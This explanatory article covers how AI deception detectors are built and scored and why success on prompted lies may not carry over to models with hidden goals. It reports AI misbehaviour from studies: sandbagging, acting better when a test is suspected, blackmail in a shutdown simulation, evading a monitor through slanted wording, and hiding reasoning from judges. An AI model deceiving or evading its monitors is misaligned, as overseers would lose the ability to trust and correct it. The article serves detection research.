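# Validating AI detection methods on easy cases before trusting them on hard ones

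## How AI detection methods work and how they are scored

In AI safety research, a detector is any method that takes an AI model, or a transcript of what the model wrote, and returns a verdict or score on whether it has a given property, such as lying or hiding a dangerous skill. Most work on detectors concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers first test a detector on known cases, which are models or transcripts whose true status they treat as settled, and count how often its verdicts are right. They want to use it on target cases, where nobody knows the answer.

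Developers can find many faults in a model without a deception detector. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the example of flattery. A developer can measure how often a chatbot flatters its users, and retrain it. They focus instead on strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A model capable of this might act helpfully while its developers test it and turn against them after release. It might also do badly on purpose in a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In either case, good behavior in the test is weak evidence of honesty, because an honest model and a careful deceiver would produce much the same transcript.

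The worry has some experimental support. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, edited the written reasoning of several models. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers removed passages in which it suspected a test, and less often when they added such passages, so some of the good behaviour depended on the suspicion.

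### The main kinds of detector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to separate two kinds of text, such as lies and honest answers. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually lack, but it takes little compute and does not depend on what the model writes.

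Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A chain-of-thought judge is a second language model that reads this reasoning together with the answer and gives a verdict. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The judge rated its confidence that a model had lied from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 8 or more as a lie. They withheld the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, because an instruction to lie would have revealed the answer. The method works only while models write out their real reasoning in language a judge can follow. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reported a substantial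 decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and Google DeepMind calls its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, though still legible.

A classifier can use a model's answers to follow-up questions to detect lies, without needing its activations or written reasoning. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a model 48 fixed yes/no questions after it had made a statement that might be a lie. None of the questions were about the statement. One asks whether it is ever wrong to lie, and others are close to nonsense. They reset the conversation after each question so that one answer could not affect the next, then fed all the answers into a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that turns a set of inputs into a probability. They assumed that a model that has just lied will answer such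 questions differently from one that has not. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the method with 50 questions and replaced the yes/no answers with the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no". They also trained a hybrid, in which they ask the model directly whether it lied in its last message and run a probe on the activations at the token where it replies.

Researchers train a probe for one question at a time, while tools that put activations into words are more open-ended. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. In one test, the other model had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "tree", without ever writing it. The researchers copied its activations into the oracle and asked for the word. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni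 and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used no labelled questions and answers. One copy of a model turns an activation into text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. A close match does not guarantee that the text is true. Anthropic, which developed the tool, warns in its summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that the explanations sometimes contain made-up details that appear nowhere in the transcript. Someone also has to read the text and turn it into a verdict.

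The last and simplest method is the behavioural test suite, in which testers put a model into a series of situations and count what it does. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, along with something compromising about that engineer, and the testers record whether it resorts to blackmail. Capability evaluations work the same way but use tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, is a set of programming problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. A suite measures only how a model behaves under test, and people want other detectors because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness in the text its autoencoders produced on 26% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, against less than 1% of real conversations. That text can be wrong, so the figures are better treated as a hint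 than as a measurement, though the gap between them is wide.

### A deception probe, step by step

The probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because its parts are simple and later researchers have rebuilt it many times. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

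The training material consists of short factual statements, some true and some false, such as the claim that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. Researchers pair each statement with two prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be "an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest person" with "a deceptive person". The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply, rather than having the model write it, so that only the instruction differs between the two versions.

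Natarajan and colleagues also drop the end of each statement. For example, a statement cut to "The blue whale is the" could still end with "largest" or "smallest". They say this stops the probe from learning to recognise true and false sentences, and pushes it towards whatever trace the instruction to deceive has left in the activations. Their version uses every token that remains after the cut, whereas Cooney and colleagues trained theirs on only the last five. This difference probably matters little. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and the choice of tokens explained 0.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 70.6% for the wording of the two prompts.

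Researchers next choose a layer by comparing candidates, because a probe's accuracy can depend on the layer it is trained on. Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained deception probes at each layer of several models and found that accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly after that.

At that layer each token has a list of activations, which one can write as a vector **h**. The probe is linear: it multiplies each number in **h** by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, so that

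score = **w** · **h** + b

Logistic regression finds the weights **w** and the constant b that best separate the tokens under the honest prompt from those under the deceptive one. The weights **w** define a direction in the space of activations, and a token's score measures how far its activations lie along it. Researchers score a whole reply by averaging the scores of its tokens.

The probe flags a reply as deceptive if its score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, researchers run the probe on replies from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and choose the value that 1% of the replies score above. They assume that hardly any of these replies are lies, so they treat the flagged 1% as false alarms.

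### Scoring the probe

Once the threshold is set, researchers can test the probe on replies already known to be lies or honest. The true positive rate is the share of lies it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest replies it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a true positive rate means very little without the false positive rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%.

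Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could match its published performance only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each Alpaca reply and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and set the threshold at the value that 1% of tokens exceed. The two calculations can give quite different thresholds, because pooling gives a 300-token reply a hundred times the weight of a three-token reply. Correcting the threshold lowered the true positive rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%, though Cooney and colleagues remark that one would not have expected the difference to matter much.

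The probe's weights and scores were the same, but fewer lies scored above the threshold because it had been raised. The old threshold was therefore too low, and the 96% figure depended on flagging more than 1% of ordinary replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that thresholds were unstable, and that a small change, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught.

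AUROC, a popular measure, would not have revealed the error. Short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, it is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose three lies score 9, 6 and 4, and three honest replies score 5, 3 and 2. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect ordering gives 1 and chance gives 0.5; below 0.5, lies tend to score lower than honest replies. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors whose thresholds nobody has tuned yet. However, a detector with an excellent AUROC can be useless at its current threshold. In the example, a detector with a threshold of 10 would catch no lies, but its AUROC would still be 0.89.

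Real probes can also have a high AUROC and still miss many of the cases they are meant to catch at a given threshold. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model reached an AUROC of 0.936 on one dataset but flagged none of its 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. A probe built the same way at an earlier layer had an AUROC of 0.109, close to a complete reversal of the correct ranking. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a less extreme case, from a test of AI agents that falsify things while carrying out tasks. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs with a threshold that allowed 2% false positives, and 18.9% with one that allowed 1%.

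Balanced accuracy takes the threshold into account. It is the mean of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0 on the lies, 1 on the honest replies and 0.5 overall, which is chance. The same detector would have high ordinary accuracy whenever lies are uncommon. For the corrected probe, balanced accuracy is (0.732 + 0.99) / 2, or about 0.86. That figure assumes that the 1% false positive rate on Alpaca also holds for honest replies in the role-playing scenarios, which it may not, because those replies look rather different from everyday chat. The Llama probe that missed all 139 lies cannot have a balanced accuracy above 0.5 on that dataset, even though its AUROC is 0.936.

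### When lies are rare

Balanced accuracy gives lies and honest replies equal weight, but a model in daily use might produce very few lies. Most of the replies a detector flags can then be honest, even if it catches most lies and flags only a small share of honest replies. For example, if one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and the corrected probe catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies, then out of 100,000 replies it would flag about 73 lies and 999 honest replies.

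| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| Honest replies | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All replies | 1,072 | 98,928 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,072 alarms, 73 are real, or about 7%. Someone who investigates every alarm will look into roughly fourteen honest replies for each lie, and 27 lies will get through regardless. In general, if p is the share of replies that are lies, the share of alarms that are real is

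(TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With lies at one in 100 the same probe would be right in about 43% of its alarms. In a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest replies it would be right in almost 99%, and that is the sort of set on which detectors tend to look their best.

The correction from 96% to 73.2% makes little difference here. Even if a probe caught every lie, only 9% of its alarms would be real at a rate of one lie in 1,000, because the 999 false alarms would remain. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.07%, and a threshold that strict would also miss more lies. An investigator who wants a shortlist of transcripts to read may accept one real lie in every fourteen or fifteen alarms, but a single alarm is not enough evidence to shut down a model or call it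 a liar.

Both rates in this calculation come from known cases. The 73.2% comes from role-playing scenarios, where it is debatable whether the model lies at all, and the 1% comes from everyday chat. People most want to test models that have picked up a hidden goal in training and work to conceal it. Cooney and colleagues found that the probe does much worse on models they had trained to lie, and even then they knew what each model was hiding. Testers don't have the correct answers for a model whose goal is unknown, so they can't calculate either rate. Anyone who relies on the probe for such a model needs some reason to think that 73.2% and 1% still apply.

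## What separates easy cases from hard ones, and what success on the easy ones implies

A test case can be easy in two senses. It is easy to label if people can determine its true status with little doubt, and easy to detect if the sign the detector picks up is strong. Researchers need cases that are easy to label because they can't score a detector's verdict without knowing the right answer. They learn much less from cases that are easy to detect, since a poor detector gets those right too.

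| | Easy to detect | Hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to label | A model gives a wrong answer to a trivia question because its prompt tells it to lie | A model denies a belief that researchers trained into it, and nothing in its reply gives the belief away |
| Hard to label | A model playing a secret agent denies that a facility exists | A model hides a goal that it picked up in ordinary training |

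The most useful test case is easy to label and hard to detect. A medical equivalent would be a pregnancy test taken a few days into a pregnancy. A scan weeks later will settle whether the woman was pregnant, but on the day of the test her body has produced little of the hormone that the test measures. The secret agent in the table comes from MASK, a public set of honesty tests. One of its prompts casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House. The falsehood is easy to spot, but Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model playing this role is trying to deceive anyone.

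Cases that are easy to label also tend to be easy to detect, because evidence clear enough to convince a researcher is often clear enough for a detector. If a prompt orders a model to lie, the prompt gives the researcher the label, but the order may also leave a trace in the activations that a probe can find. Medical researchers have the same difficulty. UCSF's course chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately often include people whose condition is more clear-cut than doctors find it in practice.

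Test cases for lie detection are also limited to lies that some method can already expose. To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite, and Cooney and colleagues point out that this is itself a form of lie detection. A partial solution is to take the label from evidence that the detector does not get. Cooney and colleagues trained models to reveal a belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their replies. One model, trained to believe that its user is female, translates "I went" into French with the feminine "allée", but tells a user who asks that it has no information about their gender. This denial is a hard case with a fairly secure label for a detector that uses only that reply, and a much easier case for a judge that also reads the reasoning.

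At a workshop held by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, one group of researchers collected around 30 ideas for testing lie detectors, according to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026). The group gave its highest rating to a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a hidden deceptive task and another team has to catch it. The first team knows the answer and has an incentive to make the case hard. The lower-rated ideas included transcripts in which a prompt simply instructs a model to deceive.

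### How known cases differ from target cases

A detector can handle one source of difficulty and fail on another, so it helps to list the sources separately. Known cases tend to differ from target cases in six ways.

- In most known cases a prompt makes the model lie, whereas the target model would have learned to lie in training. For a test set called Varied Deception, Cooney and colleagues chose trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again under one of 64 prompts that push it to lie through pressure, role play or direct instruction.
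- Known cases often involve weak models. Many researchers who train models to lie have used Llama 3.3 70B. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranks it below a newer reasoning model with only 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- The model in a known case may write out the reasoning behind its deception. Cooney and colleagues trained models to do badly at maths questions in English, and on average these models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. A target model might keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning.
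- Researchers usually plant the behaviour in a known case, whereas in a target case it would arise without anyone intending it. Smith and colleagues discuss an example that falls in between. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The researchers had rigged the rewards, but nobody had shown the model that strategy.
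- With a planted behaviour, researchers can compare the model with its base model. Cooney and colleagues started from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two open models, so they could run the same test before and after the extra training. An outsider who suspects a commercial model of hiding something usually has no earlier version that is known to be free of the problem.
- A target model may recognise that someone is testing it, as in the OpenAI and Apollo Research study, where models behaved better when they suspected a test.

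Known cases are usually easier in several of these ways at once. When a detector fails on a harder set, researchers cannot tell which difference caused the failure unless they change one at a time. Cooney and colleagues did this for the models with a secret belief about the user's gender. They gave the written instructions behind the training to a model without that training, as a prompt, which kept the behaviour and removed the training. Two of their detectors were near chance even on this prompted version, so training could not fully explain the detectors' failure.

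### The inference from known to target cases

Someone who trusts a detector because it passed a test on known cases is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The detector works on the known cases.
2. Target cases carry the same signal that the detector uses in the known cases.
3. The threshold that separates positives from negatives among the known cases also separates them among the target cases.
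4. Therefore, the detector works on the target cases.

A test on known cases gives direct evidence for only the first of these. Even that evidence depends on correct labels and enough cases of different kinds.

Smith and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the signal is the same, using a scale of deception borrowed from research on animals. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. A dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is probably right.

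The same question applies to language models. Researchers have trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is named Alice, and Smith and colleagues think it is probably carrying out a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. They see no reason to assume that such reflexes have much in common, inside the model, with planned deception, so a detector that identifies the reflexes perfectly could be useless for planned deception. They acknowledge some reason for optimism, since machine learning methods trained on simple examples have often worked on complex ones. But researchers lack the examples of planned deception they would need to check whether that has happened here.

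A detection method's threshold can fail even when its scores still carry some signal. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, the deception probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, which is close to chance. This failure is easier to repair than a missing signal, because a tester could reset the threshold on target transcripts known to be honest. For a model that may have a hidden goal, though, the tester would first have to know which transcripts were honest.

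### A limit on how much worse a detector can do

The argument has a mathematical counterpart. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from one kind of data, the source, and then have to work on another, the target. Their example is a spam filter that learned from one group of users' email and now has to work for somebody new. Leaving aside a correction for limited samples, they proved that for any classifier h,

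ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

For a detector, the source error ε_S(h) is the share of known cases it gets wrong, and ε_T(h) is the share of target cases it gets wrong.

The divergence, d, measures how different the known cases and the target cases are for the type of classifier in use, such as linear probes at a given layer. Any two of these probes disagree with each other at some rate on the known cases and at some rate on the target cases. The largest gap between the two rates, over all pairs of probes, is ½d. If some pair disagrees on 3% of known cases and 23% of target cases, ½d is at least 0.2.

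λ is the lowest value that a single classifier of this type can achieve for its error on the known cases plus its error on the target cases. If λ is large, no training method can produce a classifier of this type that is good at both.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h\*. On the target cases, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on the target cases than on the known cases. On the known cases, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their errors there. The target-case error of h is therefore at most its known-case error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h\*'s errors on the known and target cases.

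For instance, a detector that is wrong on 4% of known cases, with ½d at 0.10 and λ at 0.05, is wrong on at most 19% of target cases. The true figure may be much lower, so a large divergence doesn't show that a detector will fail.

Researchers can estimate the divergence d without knowing which target cases are lies. They mix known and target transcripts and train a classifier to tell which set each one came from. Strictly, this classifier has to come from a slightly richer family than the probes, one that can mark where two probes disagree. If the best such classifier does no better than chance, d is small. If it separates the sets perfectly, ½d is 1 and the ceiling on error is useless, because no error rate exceeds 100%. A difference in length or subject matter may be enough to separate the sets, even if it is unrelated to lying.

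The correction for limited samples is another obstacle. For a linear probe that takes 5,000 activations as input, Ben-David and colleagues' formula adds about 1.5 to the ceiling on the error rate at 95% confidence, even with a million unlabelled examples from each set. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is more useful for identifying the conditions a probe needs to succeed than for calculating its error rate.

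Unlabelled data cannot reveal λ. Suppose the target transcripts produced exactly the same distribution of activations as the known ones, but the pattern that marks a lie among the known cases marked an honest reply among the targets. No classifier could tell the two sets apart, so d would be 0. Yet a probe with an error of 2% on the known cases would have an error of 98% on the target cases. Every classifier's two errors would add up to 1, so λ would be 1, but discovering this would require labelling some target cases.

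For spam, a small λ is a reasonable assumption because people mostly agree on what spam is. For lie detection, a small λ would mean a single probe could detect both a model that lies on instruction and one that hides a goal of its own. Assuming this is close to assuming that the signal is the same in both cases, so the theorem doesn't independently support that premise.

In a later paper, Ben-David et al. (2010) showed that trying to close the gap by giving more weight to the known cases that most resemble the unlabelled targets can sometimes greatly increase the error. It is safer to include labelled target cases in training. If they get a weight of α and the known cases a weight of 1 − α, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so the unknown λ matters less as α grows.

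### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Doctors face a similar problem when evaluating medical tests. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a clinical study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Their discussion of the patient "spectrum" gave rise to the term "spectrum bias", according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016).

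Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. Every measurement has some error, which rarely matters for a patient at 12 but can easily change the diagnosis for one at 7.1. A test's error rate therefore depends on how many people are near the threshold. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated the same test in two populations where 20% of people had the disease. In one, people's true values formed a single bell curve, with many of them near the threshold, and the test caught 85% of the sick and cleared 95% of the healthy. In the other, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and the figures were 98% and 99%.

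The true and false positive rates changed between the two populations, even though the share of sick people was the same. This is a different problem from false alarms outnumbering correct detections when lies are rare.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe an imaginary family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, and found that the test caught 97% of infections and cleared 97% of uninfected people. If a tenth of the doctor's patients with a cold or sore throat have a bacterial infection, these rates imply that 78% of his positive results would be right. A second study, in the general population, found that the test caught only 72% of infections and cleared 92% of uninfected people, which implies that only half would be right. If the doctor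 relied on the hospital study's rates, he would therefore overestimate how often positive results are right, even after accounting for the lower share of infections in his practice.

Doctors use a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) to monitor bowel cancer, and its measured accuracy depends on which people with and without cancer a study includes. CancerNetwork's *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer* reports that the test's sensitivity is low in early colon cancer and higher at later stages, so a study of advanced patients would overstate how well it detects early cancer. Smokers and people with inflammatory conditions also tend to have raised CEA levels, so a study that compared cancer patients only with healthy non-smokers would understate how often the test gives false positives.

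Hard negatives matter as much as hard positives, such as subtle lies, though AI researchers tend to think about the positives. A probe that separates blatant lies from everyday chat might still flag an honest model that is making a mistake, writing fiction or discussing deception.

The effect is common in medicine but not universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review that found a statistically significant link between how common a disease was and how well a test performed in about a third of 23 meta-analyses. A detector can therefore stay accurate on new cases, but its score on the old ones is not enough to show that it will.

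### The polygraph

The polygraph is an even closer precedent, because it is also a lie detector whose results are hard to check. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 194 polygraph studies, of which only 57 met its minimum standards and contained usable accuracy figures.

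Most of these studies took place in laboratories. Researchers typically had some participants commit a mock crime and then lie about it, which gave them excellent labels for who was lying. The median accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.86 across 52 laboratory datasets. But the cases were unrealistic, because many participants were students or military trainees, and little happened to anyone the examiner judged a liar.

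Psychological theory does not settle whether higher stakes would make the test more accurate or less. Guilty people might react more strongly when they have more to lose, which would help the examiner. Innocent people who fear a false accusation might react just like guilty ones. The National Research Council found too little data to choose between these possibilities.

Field studies use real suspects, so researchers have to find out who was lying, and they have often relied on confessions. The National Research Council used an invented city to show how this can inflate the results. In its example, 200 of 300 guilty suspects fail the test, a true positive rate of 67%. Police press harder on suspects who fail, so 30% of them confess, compared with 10% of those who pass. That gives 60 confessions from those who failed and 10 from those who passed. A researcher who counts only confessed liars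 will find that 60 of 70 failed the test and report a true positive rate of 86%.

The polygraph performed no better in this example than it did before. Most of the liars it missed never confessed, so the researcher did not know about them. Something similar can happen with a judge that reads a model's chain of thought. When Cooney and colleagues built their test set, they discarded transcripts in which the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The judge was therefore tested mostly on the lies it was best able to catch, and Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains its high score.

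The seven field datasets had a median accuracy index of 0.89, close to the laboratory figure, but the committee concluded that both figures were probably too high, for different reasons. Accuracy also varied greatly between laboratory studies. At a false positive rate of roughly 10%, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%, so a threshold that worked well in one study might have missed half the liars in another.

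The US government mainly wanted to know whether the polygraph could screen employees for spies. Nearly all the evidence came from questions about a specific incident, such as whether someone took a particular file. Screening questions are vaguer, and an employee may not be sure whether a careless remark counts as revealing secrets. The committee accepted that the polygraph detects lies about specific incidents at well above chance, but said that generalising from those studies to screening "is not justified". It did not show that screening fails. Only one field study of screening had usable data, and that study was flawed.

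### How many kinds of case a test includes

A test set can contain thousands of transcripts but very few kinds of case. Transcripts from the same model share its training, hidden behaviour and style of reasoning, so a detector that catches one of its lies will probably catch most of the others. The number of kinds in the test set is therefore a better guide than the number of transcripts to how a detector will do on a new kind of model.

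Suppose a detector catches 13 out of 13 independent model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to show some behaviour. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of 13 catches in a row is (1 − p)¹³. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

Despite its perfect record, the detector could therefore still miss about one organism in five. It would need to catch 59 organisms without a miss to bring the upper bound on its miss rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

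The 13 organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained were not independent. They had seven types of hidden behaviour from three families, and all used one of two closely related base models. No detector in the study had a perfect record. If one had, the bound would depend on what counted as a separate case.

| What counts as one case | Number of cases | Miss rate still compatible with no misses |
|---|---|---|
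| A question about the hidden behaviour | 288 | 1% |
| A trained model | 13 | 21% |
| A type of hidden behaviour | 7 | 35% |
| A family of behaviours | 3 | 63% |

The right row depends on how similar the cases are. If a detector that catches one type in a family nearly always catches the rest, the row for three is more accurate than the row for 13.

All four figures are also valid only if the cases were drawn at random from the population where the detector will be used. Nobody can do this for models with hidden goals, since there is no list of them to draw from. Researchers instead choose behaviours that they can think of, train and verify. Cooney and colleagues left out one organism because it would not lie consistently enough to produce training data for the detectors. This was sensible, but an inconsistent liar might also have been harder to catch. Even with random sampling, 13 successes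 would only put an upper limit of 21% on the miss rate, and with cases selected this way, the miss rate for target models could be higher.

### Holding out kinds of case and grading them

Researchers commonly split a dataset at random, train a detector on one part and test it on the rest. Both parts then contain transcripts of every type, so the test cannot show how well the detector works on an unfamiliar type. A better test holds out a whole type. With seven types of hidden behaviour, researchers would train the detector and set its threshold on six, test it on the seventh, and repeat until they have tested it on each type.

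The held-out kind must play no part in choosing the layer, the threshold or any other setting. Cooney and colleagues followed a limited version of this rule, tuning their detectors on 3,000 samples and testing them on about 5,000 others with different trivia questions and prompts. This guards against a detector that only responds to the wording of particular prompts, but all the cases were still prompted lies about trivia.

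Researchers should also report each kind separately. If a detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.9 on six kinds and 0.5 on the seventh, its average is 0.84, even though it does no better than chance on the seventh. Usher-Smith and colleagues similarly urge medical researchers to report how severe the patients' disease was and how accuracy varied between groups. At the FAR.AI workshop, 12 of 15 voters thought researchers must document how a detector transfers to new kinds of data, and one group proposed that anyone who trains a detector should study at least two.

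Grading cases by difficulty shows how a detector's accuracy changes as cases get harder. Researchers choose the scale before they run the detector, such as how capable the models are or how hard they try to keep up a lie. If accuracy is 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91 on three successive grades, there is some reason to expect a fair result on the next. A drop to 0.60 on the third grade would suggest that the detector depends on something the hardest cases lack, even though its average would still be 0.83. The scale must not be based on the detector's own mistakes, because accuracy would then fall along it by construction.

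Cooney and colleagues ran a test of this kind on prompted lies, using 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, even though such models might be expected to lie better. The rank correlation between a model's capability and a detector's accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means both put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. This is encouraging if the worry is that detectors will stop working as models improve. However, the models were lying on instruction, and nobody had told them to hide it from a judge reading their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues leave open whether the trend holds for models that learn to lie in training, on which three of the four detectors did much worse.

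Researchers can also make the target cases easier, rather than making the test cases harder. Participants at the FAR.AI workshop favoured asking a model follow-up questions about its motives after it does something suspicious, then running the lie detector on its answers. Most detectors were trained on short replies. Answers to direct questions look quite similar to those replies, while a long record of an agent's work looks very different. Follow-up questions should therefore reduce what Ben-David and colleagues call the divergence. They may not reduce λ, because a model with a hidden goal could answer in the same form as a prompted liar without leaving the same trace in its activations.

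## How far the labels on known cases can be trusted

A model that gives a wrong answer may be lying or may be mistaken. Researchers can usually check whether the answer is false. To label it a lie, they also have to show that the model believed something else when it gave the answer, which they cannot check directly.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests of honesty measure accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs are correct. Their own tests measure the two separately. They ask a model what it believes in a neutral setting, then pressure it to say something else, and count a contradiction as a lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so a test that confused the two would have wrongly rated them as more honest.

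This method assumes that the model holds the same belief in both conversations, which is hard to check, according to Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They count a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict what the model does. This works well for animals because biologists know roughly what animals want. If a dog wants the food on the table, its behaviour shows whether it thinks anyone is watching. But researchers are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. A chatbot also does little except write, so when it contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement it believed.

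### Reflexes, role play and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues describe three ways in which a case that looks like strategic deception may be something else.

A model that makes a false statement may be acting on reflex, as researchers suspect of the model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is named Alice. Researchers can't tell from a single transcript. They would need to know whether the model behaves differently when the false statement would serve no purpose, for example because the user already knows the truth.

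The model may also be playing a part. When Smith and colleagues gave the secret-agent prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it described its own rigid posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue, as a novelist might. They then asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use. Most of the models found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real software developers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious, so these answers don't prove that a model sees the scenario as fiction while replying.

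A model's attempt to follow instructions can also be mistaken for lying. In a test called Harm Pressure, the user asks a multiple-choice question about biology, says that the right answer will help to build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. Smith and colleagues think the model was combining a refusal with the instruction to answer in one letter. The wrong letter looks like a lie told to prevent harm, but an answer meant to deceive the user would probably not come with that explanation.

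Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. It kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning, and stopped only when they showed it convincing evidence or used contrived prompts like those used to get around a model's safety training. If it had come to believe the claim, it was mistaken, not lying. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, it nearly always returned to its usual identity when told "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked about itself.

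Smith and colleagues think Gemini was not merely obeying its system prompt, because the instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same lasting effect. This control is weaker than it looks, since an obedient model told to pretend would also stop pretending on request. Either way, the contradiction between "I am Gemini" in one conversation and "I am Qwen" in another is poor evidence of a lie.

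### Five workarounds

Researchers could ignore intent and ask only whether a model says something it believes to be false, which is how *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines lying. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them would also catch any deception that involves them. Smith and colleagues regard this approach as promising, but all three problems still apply because the definition depends on what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger might know that its answer is false, or it might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. The definition also excludes deception through selective or slanted truths. The model that described loan applicants from disfavoured nationalities in more critical language could have misled a bank without saying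 anything false.

Written reasoning offers clearer evidence, because few people would dispute the label when a model writes that it intends to deceive the user. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models but call the approach incomplete. It labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it, so a test based on these labels can't distinguish a detector of deception from one that only detects written mentions of deception. More capable models may also plan without writing the plan down, or write it in a form that people can't read.

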